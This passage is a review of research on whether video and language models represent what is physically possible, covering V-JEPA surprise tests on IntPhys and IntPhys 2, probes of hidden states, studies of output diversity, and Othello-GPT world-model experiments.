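For example, a prediction of (2, 5) and an actual representation of (3, 1) give a surprise of 1 + 4 = 5. The researchers move this window through the video two frames at a time, then take the average or maximum surprise as the video's score. They count the higher-scoring video in each pair as the impossible one, so guessing would be right half the time.

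The pairing matters because an impossible event raises the surprise score only slightly. In videos about object permanence, the principle that objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.56, and the impossible video in a pair scored only 0.008 higher on average than the possible one. Scores for possible videos had a standard deviation of 0.016 across scenes, twice that difference, so a busy possible scene can easily score higher than a simple impossible one.

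### High scores in simple scenes

Garrido and colleagues used two sets of simulated videos, IntPhys and GRASP, and one set showing real objects, InfLevel. V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, 66% of GRASP pairs and 62% of InfLevel pairs. It was the only model to do significantly better than untrained networks on all three sets. The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, two language models that accept video, which video in each pair broke the laws of physics. Both did only slightly better than untrained networks, as did VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels.

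The IntPhys result also held on a larger private test set. The table shows error rates for V-JEPA and, from an earlier study, for people. For single videos, the error rate is the chance that a randomly chosen possible video scores as more surprising than a randomly chosen impossible one.

| Principle | V-JEPA, pairs | People, pairs | V-JEPA, single videos | People, single videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
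| Object permanence | 0.3% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Shape constancy | 0.0% | 14.5% | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Continuity of motion | 0.1% | 30.0% | 29.7% | 38.0% |

V-JEPA's near-perfect scores depend on having a matched video for comparison. For single videos, the researchers had to use the maximum surprise instead of the average, and errors became much more common, especially when the crucial event happened behind a screen. For continuity, the model's error rate was 7.8% when the event was visible and 43.9% when it was hidden, not far from guessing. People's error rate also rose, from 28% to 47%.

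Scores on the other benchmarks are lower on average, but they vary widely between principles. A smaller V-JEPA model scored 98% on GRASP videos about support, in which objects should fall when nothing holds them up. It was not significantly better than untrained networks on solidity or collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned less about interactions between objects because such interactions are less frequent in its training videos, which would fit the frequency account. Some InfLevel videos are also unfair to a model with a short memory. To judge whether an object should fall through a cup, the model has to remember an earlier clip that shows whether the cup has a bottom.

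The type of training footage seems to matter more than the amount. Training on only 128 hours of tutorial videos gave more than 70% accuracy on every IntPhys principle, while training on a large collection of short clips of hand and object motions gave accuracy close to chance.

### Harder scenes

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with realistic lighting, varied backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. Its 1,416 videos cover permanence, continuity, solidity (objects can't pass through each other) and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure).

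Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick on it, and either continues straight or changes direction. The two possible versions are those in which the ball continues straight with no brick or changes direction with one. A viewer needs to know both how the ball moves and whether there is a brick to tell whether a video is possible, as in the design that crossed ovens and freezers with baking and freezing.

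This design controls for how hard each path is to predict. Suppose a model's error is 2 for any straight path and 5 for any change of direction, whether or not there is a brick. The model gets the pair without the brick right, because the change of direction is impossible there, but gets the pair with the brick wrong, because the change of direction is now the possible event. Its accuracy is 50%, so a model can score reliably higher only by responding to the combination of path and obstacle.

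| | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | Original IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | – |
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | – |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |

The models' scores on the main set are inflated because Bordes and colleagues tried a range of settings and reported each model's best run. People judged one video at a time, and three people voted on each. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how systems from late 2026 would do.

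Cosmos scored 85% on the original IntPhys, which complicates Garrido and colleagues' conclusion about predicting in representation space. Bordes and colleagues classify Cosmos as a pixel-prediction model because it predicts compressed images to generate video. The test is evidently also easy for at least one model that doesn't use the JEPA approach.

The low scores on IntPhys 2 may come from losing track of hidden objects rather than from failing to learn that objects persist. Objects stay hidden for longer than in the older tests, and V-JEPA processes only a few seconds of video at a time. If a model has lost track of a ball, it can't be surprised when the ball is missing. The models were also close to chance when the camera was fixed, so camera movement doesn't explain the low scores.

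Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, asked whether the training videos were the problem. They trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of footage from cameras worn by three young children, and it scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three comparison models scored between 52% and 54%. One of them, V-JEPA 2, had trained on over 1.7 million hours of video and scored 52%, so more data didn't produce a clear advantage.

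In *Time-JEPA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a newer model, V-JEPA 2.1, on videos of driving, robots and people while also training it to estimate measured physical quantities such as speed and joint angles. Adding the measurements made the model's representations far more informative about motion. In rainy driving scenes, the error in reconstructing a car's path was 1.86 meters, compared with 4.15 meters for a version fine-tuned on the same videos without the measurements.

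The effect on surprise was much smaller. On 2,048 GRASP pairs covering eight principles, accuracy was 57.8% with the measurements and 55.6% without them. Li and colleagues used one random seed for their main fine-tuning runs, so some of this gain could be due to chance. The 57.8% also can't be compared directly with the 66% in the earlier work, because Garrido and colleagues chose the amount of preceding video that gave the best accuracy for each principle. Still, the contrast with the driving result suggests that a model can represent motion much more accurately without getting much better at this test.

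### What an average can hide

Su and colleagues also plotted surprise over time for two pairs of videos, one that every V-JEPA model they tested got right and one that every model got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were very similar. They conclude that accuracy based on average surprise is highly sensitive to noise. Two pairs are only an illustration of this, but the small differences that Garrido and colleagues measured on the easier IntPhys videos are consistent with it. Noise alone can't explain the 98% accuracy on those videos, however, because random differences would make surprise higher for the impossible video only half the time.

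Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, looked at the places where the surprise occurs. The V-JEPA models divide video into small patches, and Xu and Cai marked the patches and moments in which evidence of a violation is visible. They then calculated the score for a pair in two ways, once over all predicted patches and once over only the marked ones:

score = error for the impossible video − error for the possible video

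Adding up the error over a whole frame can hide a model's response to an impossible event. Suppose a frame has 196 patches, and a vanished ball raises the error by 0.07 in each of 4 patches. If the error in each of the other 192 happens to be 0.002 lower than in the possible video, the total difference is 4 × 0.07 − 192 × 0.002 = −0.104. The possible video then has the higher total error and looks more surprising, even though the model responded strongly where the ball should have been.

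In one real pair, the score was 0.069 in the marked patches but −0.017 overall. In another, the score was −0.032 in the marked patches but slightly positive overall, so the model got the pair right for a reason unrelated to the violation.

Xu and Cai compared the local and overall scores on 150 pairs from the Physical Concepts dataset, using a partly trained model that had learned from children's head-camera footage. Both scores were right for 47 pairs and both were wrong for 60. Only the local score was right for 24, and only the overall score for 19, so the two disagreed on 28.7% of the pairs. This figure comes from a weak model, however, as the local score was right for 47% of the pairs and the overall score for 44%, which is no better than guessing.

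On continuity, the model that Su and colleagues trained scored about 80% overall but only 54% in the marked patches, so most of its apparent success came from differences elsewhere in the video or after the violation. The largest version of the original V-JEPA rose from 68% to 73%, so its responses were at least in the right place. Local scoring can therefore expose a misleading overall score, but it doesn't lower every model's score.

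### Hard to predict, or impossible?

Even when a model's prediction error is high in the part of the video where a violation occurs, the violation may not be the cause. In one pair of IntPhys videos, three of the four models Xu and Cai tested had a higher error for the possible event than for the impossible one in the patches where the violation occurred. They suggest that the possible video may contain motion that the impossible one lacks, though they haven't tested this. This is plausible because a moving ball is harder to predict than the empty floor left behind when a ball vanishes.

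An impossible video can also surprise a model more because it contains more motion. Garrido and colleagues relabeled the InfLevel videos on the assumption that every cup has a bottom, so that models no longer needed to remember the earlier clip. In the possible video, an object drops into the cup and nothing more happens. In the impossible one, it falls through and bounces on the table, which is harder to predict. Accuracy rose for V-JEPA, but also for VideoMAEv2 and untrained networks. Untrained networks have learned nothing about cups, so the improvement can't all come from knowledge of physics.

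To test whether a model responds to a broken physical law or just to unusual pixels, researchers need a control that changes the picture a lot without breaking the law. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compares an abrupt change in an object's color with an object that jumps to a new place, and reports that its small JEPA reliably detects physically implausible events. A stronger response to the jump would show that the model isn't merely reacting to changed pixels. But the model might still not represent the jump as impossible, because a movement much larger than any between frames in training is also unfamiliar.

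The four-video design of IntPhys 2 has the same limitation. It controls for the difficulty of the path, but ordinary footage still never shows a ball rolling straight through a brick. On the frequency and association accounts, this combination could produce high surprise in a model because it is new. To rule this out, researchers would need to include possible events that are just as unfamiliar.

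None of the violation-of-expectation experiments by Garrido, Bordes, Su, Xu and Cai, or Li and their colleagues includes rare but possible events as a control. They compare videos of impossible events with videos of possible events that are meant to be ordinary. The gumball-machine study of children did include such a control, the improbable draw. A similar video test might show a ball roll behind a screen and come out the other side, bounce back off a hidden object, or be gone when the screen drops. If surprise only measures how unfamiliar an event is, a sufficiently rare bounce should produce as much surprise as the disappearance.

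Existing evidence suggests that possible events can produce large errors. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA's prediction error spikes when an object enters the scene, because the model can't predict its arrival. On IntPhys, they removed such spikes by calculating the error with several different amounts of preceding video and keeping the lowest value. This correction is sensible for a test of physics, but the need for it shows that the raw error doesn't distinguish an impossible event from one that is hard to predict.

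However, high surprise at the bounce would not prove that a model lacks a variable for possibility, because even a model with perfect knowledge of physics should make large errors when something unlikely happens. Prediction error also differs from improbability, because V-JEPA makes one prediction instead of assigning a probability to each outcome. Suppose a ball reaches a fork and goes left or right equally often, and the representation records these outcomes as −1 and 1. A prediction of 0 has an average error of 1, and no other prediction does better. If the ball then passed straight through the wall between the two paths, at position 0, the error would be zero, making this impossible outcome less surprising than either possible one.

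It therefore makes sense to look inside the model, as with string probability. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that probes begin to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos about a third of the way through the encoder. Probe accuracy is highest in the middle layers and falls toward the output, where V-JEPA's surprise is measured, so a surprise score could miss information the model has computed.

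Physics probes are much less successful on IntPhys 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) reports that a probe on a large V-JEPA 2 model separated possible from impossible videos with about 58% accuracy, while another identified which of four appearances a clip had with about 98% accuracy. The two tasks differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show that the model stores more information about appearance than about physics. The physics probe outperformed one that used only simple pixel statistics, so it picked up something beyond color and frame-to-frame change. But the physics probes in both studies, like the modal difference vectors, could be tracking how unfamiliar an event is rather than whether it could happen.

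## Do models keep rare but open alternatives in view?

A video model that makes a single prediction can't show that a ball might go either left or right at a fork. A language model seems better able to represent alternatives, because it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After "She left her keys in the", it might give "car" a probability of 0.5 and "coat" 0.2. These probabilities could come from keeping two locations in mind, as a person searching for her keys does, or from something much simpler.

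A model can spread its next-token probabilities over many tokens, list alternatives when asked, and carry information in its hidden states about outcomes it never writes. Only the last of these would amount to keeping an unchosen alternative in view, and a spread-out distribution doesn't show that a model does it.

One reason is that several texts can describe the same outcome. To get from text to outcomes, the method in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) groups continuations by meaning. In the simplest case, one adds up the probabilities within each group:

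P(outcome) = sum of P(text) over every text that describes the outcome

If a model divides a probability of 0.6 among "car", "Honda" and "vehicle", its distribution is spread out, but all three words may refer to the same place. A distribution can also be narrow while the answer is still open, as when a model is almost certain to begin its answer to a hard question with "The". And an n-gram model produces a spread-out distribution after "keys in the" from counts of past cases, without representing where the keys could be.

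Listing alternatives is a different ability from giving varied answers. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) asked ChatGPT 40 times for one plausible next word and got very little variety, so it also asked once for 40 words. A model that nearly always picks the same word may still be able to name others. But the model writes a list one item at a time, so the list doesn't show that it represented the later items before it was asked.

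### How likely is an effect?

*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models judge outcomes that are neither certain nor ruled out. The study took 105 situations from an older test and paired each with two possible effects, for a total of 210 items. For example, a drought was paired with crops perishing and with water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 people rated each effect from 0 (definitely not the effect) to 100 (definitely the effect). Eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-R1, rated each item 30 times.

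People used the whole scale, and they disagreed most about effects of intermediate likelihood. The models rarely used the middle of the scale. Their typical ratings were close to people's for very likely and very unlikely effects, but not for those in between.

To compare whole distributions, Kamath and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. If half the people answer 40, half answer 60 and a model always answers 90, the distance is (50 + 30) / 2 = 40. The distances between models and people were far larger than those between two groups of people. Pooling all the models' answers reduced the gap but didn't close it.

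The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's ratings were less spread out than the human ratings on all 210 items, and the other models almost never matched the human spread. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, often led to endless strings of random tokens before the answers became as varied as people's. Giving the model a different persona for each answer didn't produce human-level variation either.

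This lack of variation is weak evidence about whether models keep alternatives in view. The human ratings vary because different people gave them. One person who thinks an effect has a 60% chance should answer about 60 every time, and so should a model that represents the alternatives perfectly. A closer comparison would be with one person asked 30 times. The shortage of middling answers is more informative, since it suggests that the models give too little weight to one side of an open question, at least by people's standards.

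The models' written reasoning looks quite different from their ratings. Kamath and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen reasoning traces and found that 90 explicitly included alternative outcomes. When the question was whether someone with a flat bicycle tire pumped air into it, Kimi K2's reasoning included the possibility that the person might instead replace the tube, go to a shop or not fix it at all. The models' prompt didn't include a request for other possible effects, although the instructions for people did.

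It is less clear that these alternatives influence the ratings. Kamath and colleagues caution that a trace may not faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer. In a follow-up with 30 items, raising the reasoning effort never significantly changed a model's median rating. But traces tended to be longer for items that people disagreed about, with a correlation of 0.50 for Gemini 3 and between 0.14 and 0.36 for the six other models with measurable traces. This suggests that the models are somewhat sensitive to how open a question is, even when their final ratings don't reflect it.

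### Producing an unlikely event on request

A model can also be tested on producing an unlikely but possible event, rather than judging one. STRIVE, the framework that the goalie and ballerina examples come from, does this by having a model invent a scene for a given verb and pick a person for each of the four grades of plausibility.

On the first attempt at 60 verbs, GPT-5.1 got all four grades right in 51.7% of sets and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 43.3%. Baghel and colleagues then gave the models up to three rounds of feedback on their mistakes, and the figures rose to 86.7% and 89.1%. A stricter score also requires a suitable scene and four people who would look different in a picture. On that score, GPT-5.1 reached 16.7% without written reasoning, 28.3% with it and 75.0% after feedback.

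However, GPT-5.1 also gave the feedback and scored the results, and the revisions stopped once it approved the scene and all four grades. Some of the improvement may therefore come from satisfying that one evaluator. When Qwen3-30B applied the stricter score to the same sets, GPT-5.1's result fell from 51.7% to 41.7% after feedback, while Sonnet's rose only from 51.7% to 56.4%.

People's ratings give a more independent check. On a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), the eight annotators gave the four grades average ratings of 1.21, 1.89, 2.58 and 3.86. The models can therefore put events in roughly the right order, but events meant to be somewhat implausible (a rating of 3) tended to be rated as more plausible.

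Baghel and colleagues also had models list candidates across the whole range of plausibility before choosing four. This didn't clearly help. On first attempts, GPT-5.1's stricter score fell from 28.3% to 13.3% when GPT-5.1 was the evaluator, but rose from 51.7% to 56.7% when Qwen was.

### Everyone's river

Models tend to give similar answers when nobody specifies how unusual the answers should be. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They converted the responses to vectors and measured their cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Average similarities between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

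Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Even when the answers expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But people have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline, so it is unclear whether models converge more than people do.

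Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and a language model labeled what each one compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses. In 132 responses, the model offered several metaphors instead of one. Of the 37 things that the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in these responses.

The effective number of ideas, which is the exponential of the entropy of their shares, measures this variety. Four equally common ideas give 4, while two ideas with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The effective number was 6.2 over all responses but 1.9 over those with a single metaphor. A model that uses the river almost every time may therefore still have learned many other metaphors. However, five of the 15 models wrote most of the lists, so this evidence doesn't apply equally to all of them.

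When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for startling imagery or for something most models wouldn't write, the responses became more varied by the study's vector measures, and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that was not statistically significant.

### Choosing the punchline first

One possible reason for the narrow range is that models learn to predict one token at a time. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of "sneakers", which connects shoes to spies, before writing the question.

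They turned this into a task with artificial data. Each "parent" in a network has several "children", and the model learns from sequences of two children followed by their shared parent. It must then generate new sequences of the same kind. The score counts only sequences that follow the rule, aren't in the training data and don't repeat one another:

score = number of different, valid, unseen sequences ÷ number of sequences generated

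If a model generates 100 sequences and 70 are valid, but 25 of those come from the training data and 5 repeat others, the remaining 40 give it a score of 0.40. On this and three similar tasks, models trained to predict several tokens at once generally scored higher and copied less than ordinary next-token models. The next-token models did learn the tasks, but less well from the same data.

Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that sampling one token at a time is hard because the correct next-token distribution averages over many possible plans:

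P(next token) = sum of P(plan) × P(next token | plan)

On this reasoning, a model may have to process many alternatives at once to get the distribution right, so a spread-out distribution would be better evidence that the model represents them. But a model can also learn an approximate distribution from familiar word sequences, without working through any plans.

Another experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues shows that varied outputs don't require a spread-out distribution. They put a random string before every training example, then gave the trained model new random strings and always took its most probable next token. The outputs were about as original and varied as those from ordinary sampling, and sometimes more so. They conjecture that each string causes the model to form a single plan. If so, the model could produce many alternatives across runs while representing only one in each.

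### Traces of answers not given

Hidden states would provide more direct evidence. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022), an early example, studied sentences that readers can easily misinterpret partway through. For the verb "lit", which can play two grammatical roles, GPT-2's hidden states revealed an ambiguity that didn't show up in surprisal because the next word happened to cause no difficulty. Hidden states can therefore reflect more than one open reading even when the output probabilities don't.

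Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for unchosen answers in the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B as it solved math problems. They used a method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), in which researchers cut off a written solution at a token, substitute likely alternatives for that token, have the model finish the solution many times and count the final answers. Repeating this at each token gives an outcome distribution for every point in the text.

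In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the task is to find the percentage profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The cost was 25, so the right answer is a 3% profit. Partway through its solution, Llama wrote that it would calculate the "loss". Continuations starting before that word often reached the right answer, but most of those starting after it ended in a 3% loss.

Zur and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's hidden state at each token. For comparison, they trained another probe on the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B as it processed the same text. Gemma's hidden states contain information about the solution so far, but not about Llama's internal computation. They measured error by KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction and about 0.11 for a prediction of 72% and 28% when two answers are equally likely.

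| Basis of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |
| Gemma's hidden states for the same text | 0.19 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |

Gemma's hidden states did nearly as well, so most of the information was available from the text alone. The remaining difference suggests that Llama's hidden states contain additional information about the answers Llama might still give. But Llama is the larger model, so its hidden states may be better for predictions about any text. Testing both probes on solutions written by Gemma would help settle this.

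The study, a workshop poster by Zur and colleagues, is also small. Its probes cover ten problems, and the test positions come from the same solutions as the training positions. Outcome distributions often stay nearly constant for many tokens, so a probe could do well by identifying which stretch of a solution a token belongs to.

Zur and colleagues also tried to steer Llama toward particular answers. For the book problem, steering toward the right answer worked better at points where that answer was already more likely, with a correlation of 0.57. After Llama had written "loss", steering hardly worked at all. One would expect this if the alternative was available early on and then disappeared, rather than remaining something Llama could return to.

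General uncertainty is easier to detect than particular alternatives, but it is weaker evidence that a model keeps those alternatives in view. *U-Space* (2026) reads several kinds of uncertainty from hidden states and can induce uncertainty by steering. A model could represent that a question is ambiguous without representing the possible answers, just as a person can feel unsure without having a second answer in mind. The paper also notes that its token-by-token readings don't establish that these representations influence what the model writes.

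Even perfect predictions of the answers a model didn't choose would only show what the model might write, not what could happen. The book can't have sold at a loss, so that alternative was just a mistake Llama was likely to make. A test of rare but open outcomes would need a story that could develop in several ways, and a probe that detects the unlikely developments as well as the one the model goes on to tell.

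### Imagination as adding a dimension

An alternative that requires a distinction a system can't represent can't be among those it keeps in view. Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, proposes a formal account of how a system could acquire such a distinction. In this account, a system's concepts are the dimensions of a space, and its experiences are vectors. Whatever part of an experience lies outside the space is a residual, which the existing concepts can't describe. The system adds a dimension only if this lowers the total cost:

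cost = sum of the squared lengths of the residuals + λ × number of dimensions

The number λ is the penalty for adding a dimension. The rule is a form of the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of the data is the shortest one, counting the length of the description scheme itself. Suppose a system can represent only horizontal position and experiences (3, 4) and (1, 2). The residuals have lengths 4 and 2, so their squares add 16 + 4 = 20 to the total being minimized. A vertical dimension would remove all of this, so the system should add it if λ is below 20. A dimension that explains nothing new would only add λ to the total, so the system never adds it.

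On this account, imagination means testing whether a new dimension would compress experience better, using imagined experiences alongside real ones. An imagined experience may have a residual in a new direction, which makes another dimension a candidate, or it may strengthen the case for an existing candidate. For example, if λ is 10 and a single real experience leaves a squared residual of 4, the system rejects the new dimension. If it then imagines the same experience twice, the total rises to 12 and it accepts the dimension.

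The second mechanism is questionable because replaying an event provides no new evidence about the world. With enough replays, a system could justify giving a coincidence its own dimension, so the rule needs some limit on how much imagined experience counts.

Amornbunchornvej's proposal is theoretical. He derives testable predictions, for example that new dimensions should appear abruptly once enough unexplained experience accumulates, but reports no experiments on people or trained models. He uses language models only as an illustration and says he isn't claiming that they follow the rule.

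"Dimension" also means something different here than in research on hidden states. A modal difference vector is a direction in a space whose size the model's designers fixed before training, so finding it or steering along it doesn't expand what the model can represent. Amornbunchornvej's new dimension lies outside the existing space, so the system couldn't describe differences along it before. The closest equivalent in a trained network might be a direction that carried no useful information early in training and later came to separate possible from impossible events, but the network would still be using the same space in a new way. Amornbunchornvej's proposal also doesn't show that compressing experience would favor a dimension for possibility over any other.

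## Which experiments can tell the accounts apart?

Most tests so far use models whose training data the researchers did not choose. If such a model judges an unusual event correctly, it may have worked out the answer, or its training text may have mentioned something similar. Researchers who build the training data can decide which events it mentions and how often. They can then test the model on events they know the data doesn't mention.

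### Learning legal moves from lists of moves

Board games suit this approach because their rules define exactly which moves are possible. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change color.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games. A program generated the games by choosing legal moves without any strategy. Each token names one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

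On new games, Othello-GPT's highest-probability move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the model had memorized sequences, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%. Even if a quarter of the test games began with C5 and all the errors occurred in those games, the error rate there would be only about 0.08%.

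A model that could only look up whole sequences would have failed on the missing games. But the test is less strict than it seems because, as Li and colleagues point out, the remaining games may have led to some of the same boards through different orders of moves.

A more basic limitation is that the random games can't separate the improbable from the impossible, though they do separate what is allowed from what the model has seen. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), a follow-up that uses the same model, notes that the training moves were sampled uniformly from the legal ones. Legal moves therefore have similar probabilities, while illegal moves have a probability of zero. Any model that predicts these games well will distinguish legal from illegal moves, whether or not it represents possibility separately from probability.

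Games between experts come closer to telling the accounts apart, because experts avoid many legal moves. Othello-GPT's error rate was 5.17% when Li and colleagues trained it on championship games, but they had only about 140,000 games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of model and several amounts of data. The table shows the range of error rates for the versions not pretrained on language.

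| Training games | Random games | Championship games |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.6% to 73.6% | 20.9% to 49.8% |
| 20,000 | 23.7% to 37.8% | 4.8% to 17.7% |
| About 120,000 (all championship games) | – | 3.6% to 5.7% |
| 200,000 | 13.6% to 21.2% | – |
| 2 million | 7.7% to 16.3% | – |
| About 20 million (all random games) | below 0.1% | – |

Training on about 120,000 expert games led to fewer errors than training on two million random ones, probably because experts favor certain moves and popular moves are usually legal. A model can therefore achieve a low error rate partly by learning which moves are common. A better test of whether it represents what is possible would compare legal moves that experts almost never play with illegal moves.

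Producing two moves in a row was also harder. Even the models trained on all the random games made errors 2.8% to 6.2% of the time.

### The board or the list of legal moves?

Othello-GPT might keep track of the board, or it might use some shortcut that yields legal moves. Li and colleagues trained probes to identify the contents of each square from the model's hidden states. Their best probe, which was nonlinear, was wrong for 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard explain that linear probes did much better in the 2023 follow-up, which labeled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A probe can therefore fail because the researchers chose the wrong variable, even if the model has the information.

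A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe decodes, so Li and colleagues also edited the hidden states until the probe decoded a different state for one square. They then checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. Counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors, they found an average of 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed.

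The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59 without them. Othello-GPT could not have learned from examples which moves follow such boards. This is good evidence for something like the structure account within the game, because an internal variable drives the predictions even outside the range of the training data.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe in more detail how the model gets from the board to the legal moves. They looked for short logical rules that predict when each neuron is active. One such rule might be that a square is empty, the next square on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc, and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. Rules like this were good predictors of activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons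 in the sixth of the model's eight layers.

Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons that respond to one such pattern. When that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell to less than a tenth of its original value in 28.7% of positions, compared with 9.4% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what their rules describe, but other parts of the model must contribute too, since most moves kept at least a tenth of their probability. A model can apparently represent what is possible through many local rules, without a single signal that means "legal".

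In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether models use the board when they learn something new. They created 100 small datasets that randomly labeled lists of moves 0 or 1, except that lists leading to the same board always had the same label. They trained a model briefly on one dataset, then examined the labels it gave to other lists. A model that generalizes by board should give the same label to lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels when the boards differ.

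The Othello transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on scales where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. So although the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, learning to predict moves had not made it more inclined to generalize by board.

Vafa and colleagues found that the transformer was less likely to tell two boards apart when the boards had the same legal next moves. It scored 0.46 for these pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the four other types of model they tested showed the same pattern. When they trained models to reconstruct the whole board, the models often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

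The models may still have had other information about the board. On a new task, predicting which player had more discs, the transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no earlier training. The results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues if the transformer has information about the board but does not use it to generalize from few examples.

The set of legal next moves is exactly what is possible at that point in the game, so a model that groups boards this way has learned something about possibility. But it may not represent why those moves are possible. Suppose a new rule requires each move to trap at least two discs. Two boards with the same legal moves under the old rule may have different ones under the new rule, and only a model that represents where the discs are can predict the legal moves for each. Tests of this kind could use *MetaOthello*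 (2026), which has several versions of the game in which the same moves produce different boards.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict gravitational force. The formula that best described its answers was different for each sample of solar systems, and was never Newton's. A model can thus predict what happens extremely well without having learned the law in a form it can use for other tasks.

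A test of whether models represent what is possible also needs to include unusual events. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 models trained on chess games by having them play against five opponents designed to expose their mistakes. In ordinary tests, even the models trained on smaller datasets had produced legal moves about 95% to 97% of the time. But for most models, at least one opponent exposed a mistake nearly every time. Average accuracy on typical games can hide errors that appear only in unusual positions.

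### Removing sentences from the training text

No complete set of rules settles what is possible in ordinary language, but researchers can still control a model's training data. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 sentences with such phrases in a corpus of about 100 million words, removed them, and trained new models on the rest. They repeated some of the remaining text so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

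To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". The score compares the model's probability for a phrase with the probability one would expect from the frequencies of its words alone:

score = (1 / number of tokens) × log(model's probability ÷ probability from word frequencies)

Guessing would produce 6.25% accuracy, since the correct phrase has to win four comparisons. Models trained on the full corpus reached about 70%, and models that had seen none of the phrases still reached 47%. Models that counted sequences of two or four words scored 0% even with the full corpus.

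Misra and Mahowald suspected that the models were generalizing from more common phrases, such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way to go". When they removed these as well, the models gave the unseen phrases lower scores. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text had less effect, so the loss of data alone can't explain the drop. But one of the largest drops came from changing how much more often adjectives than numbers follow "a" or "an". The models' success seems to have come partly from related constructions and partly from the frequencies of short word sequences.

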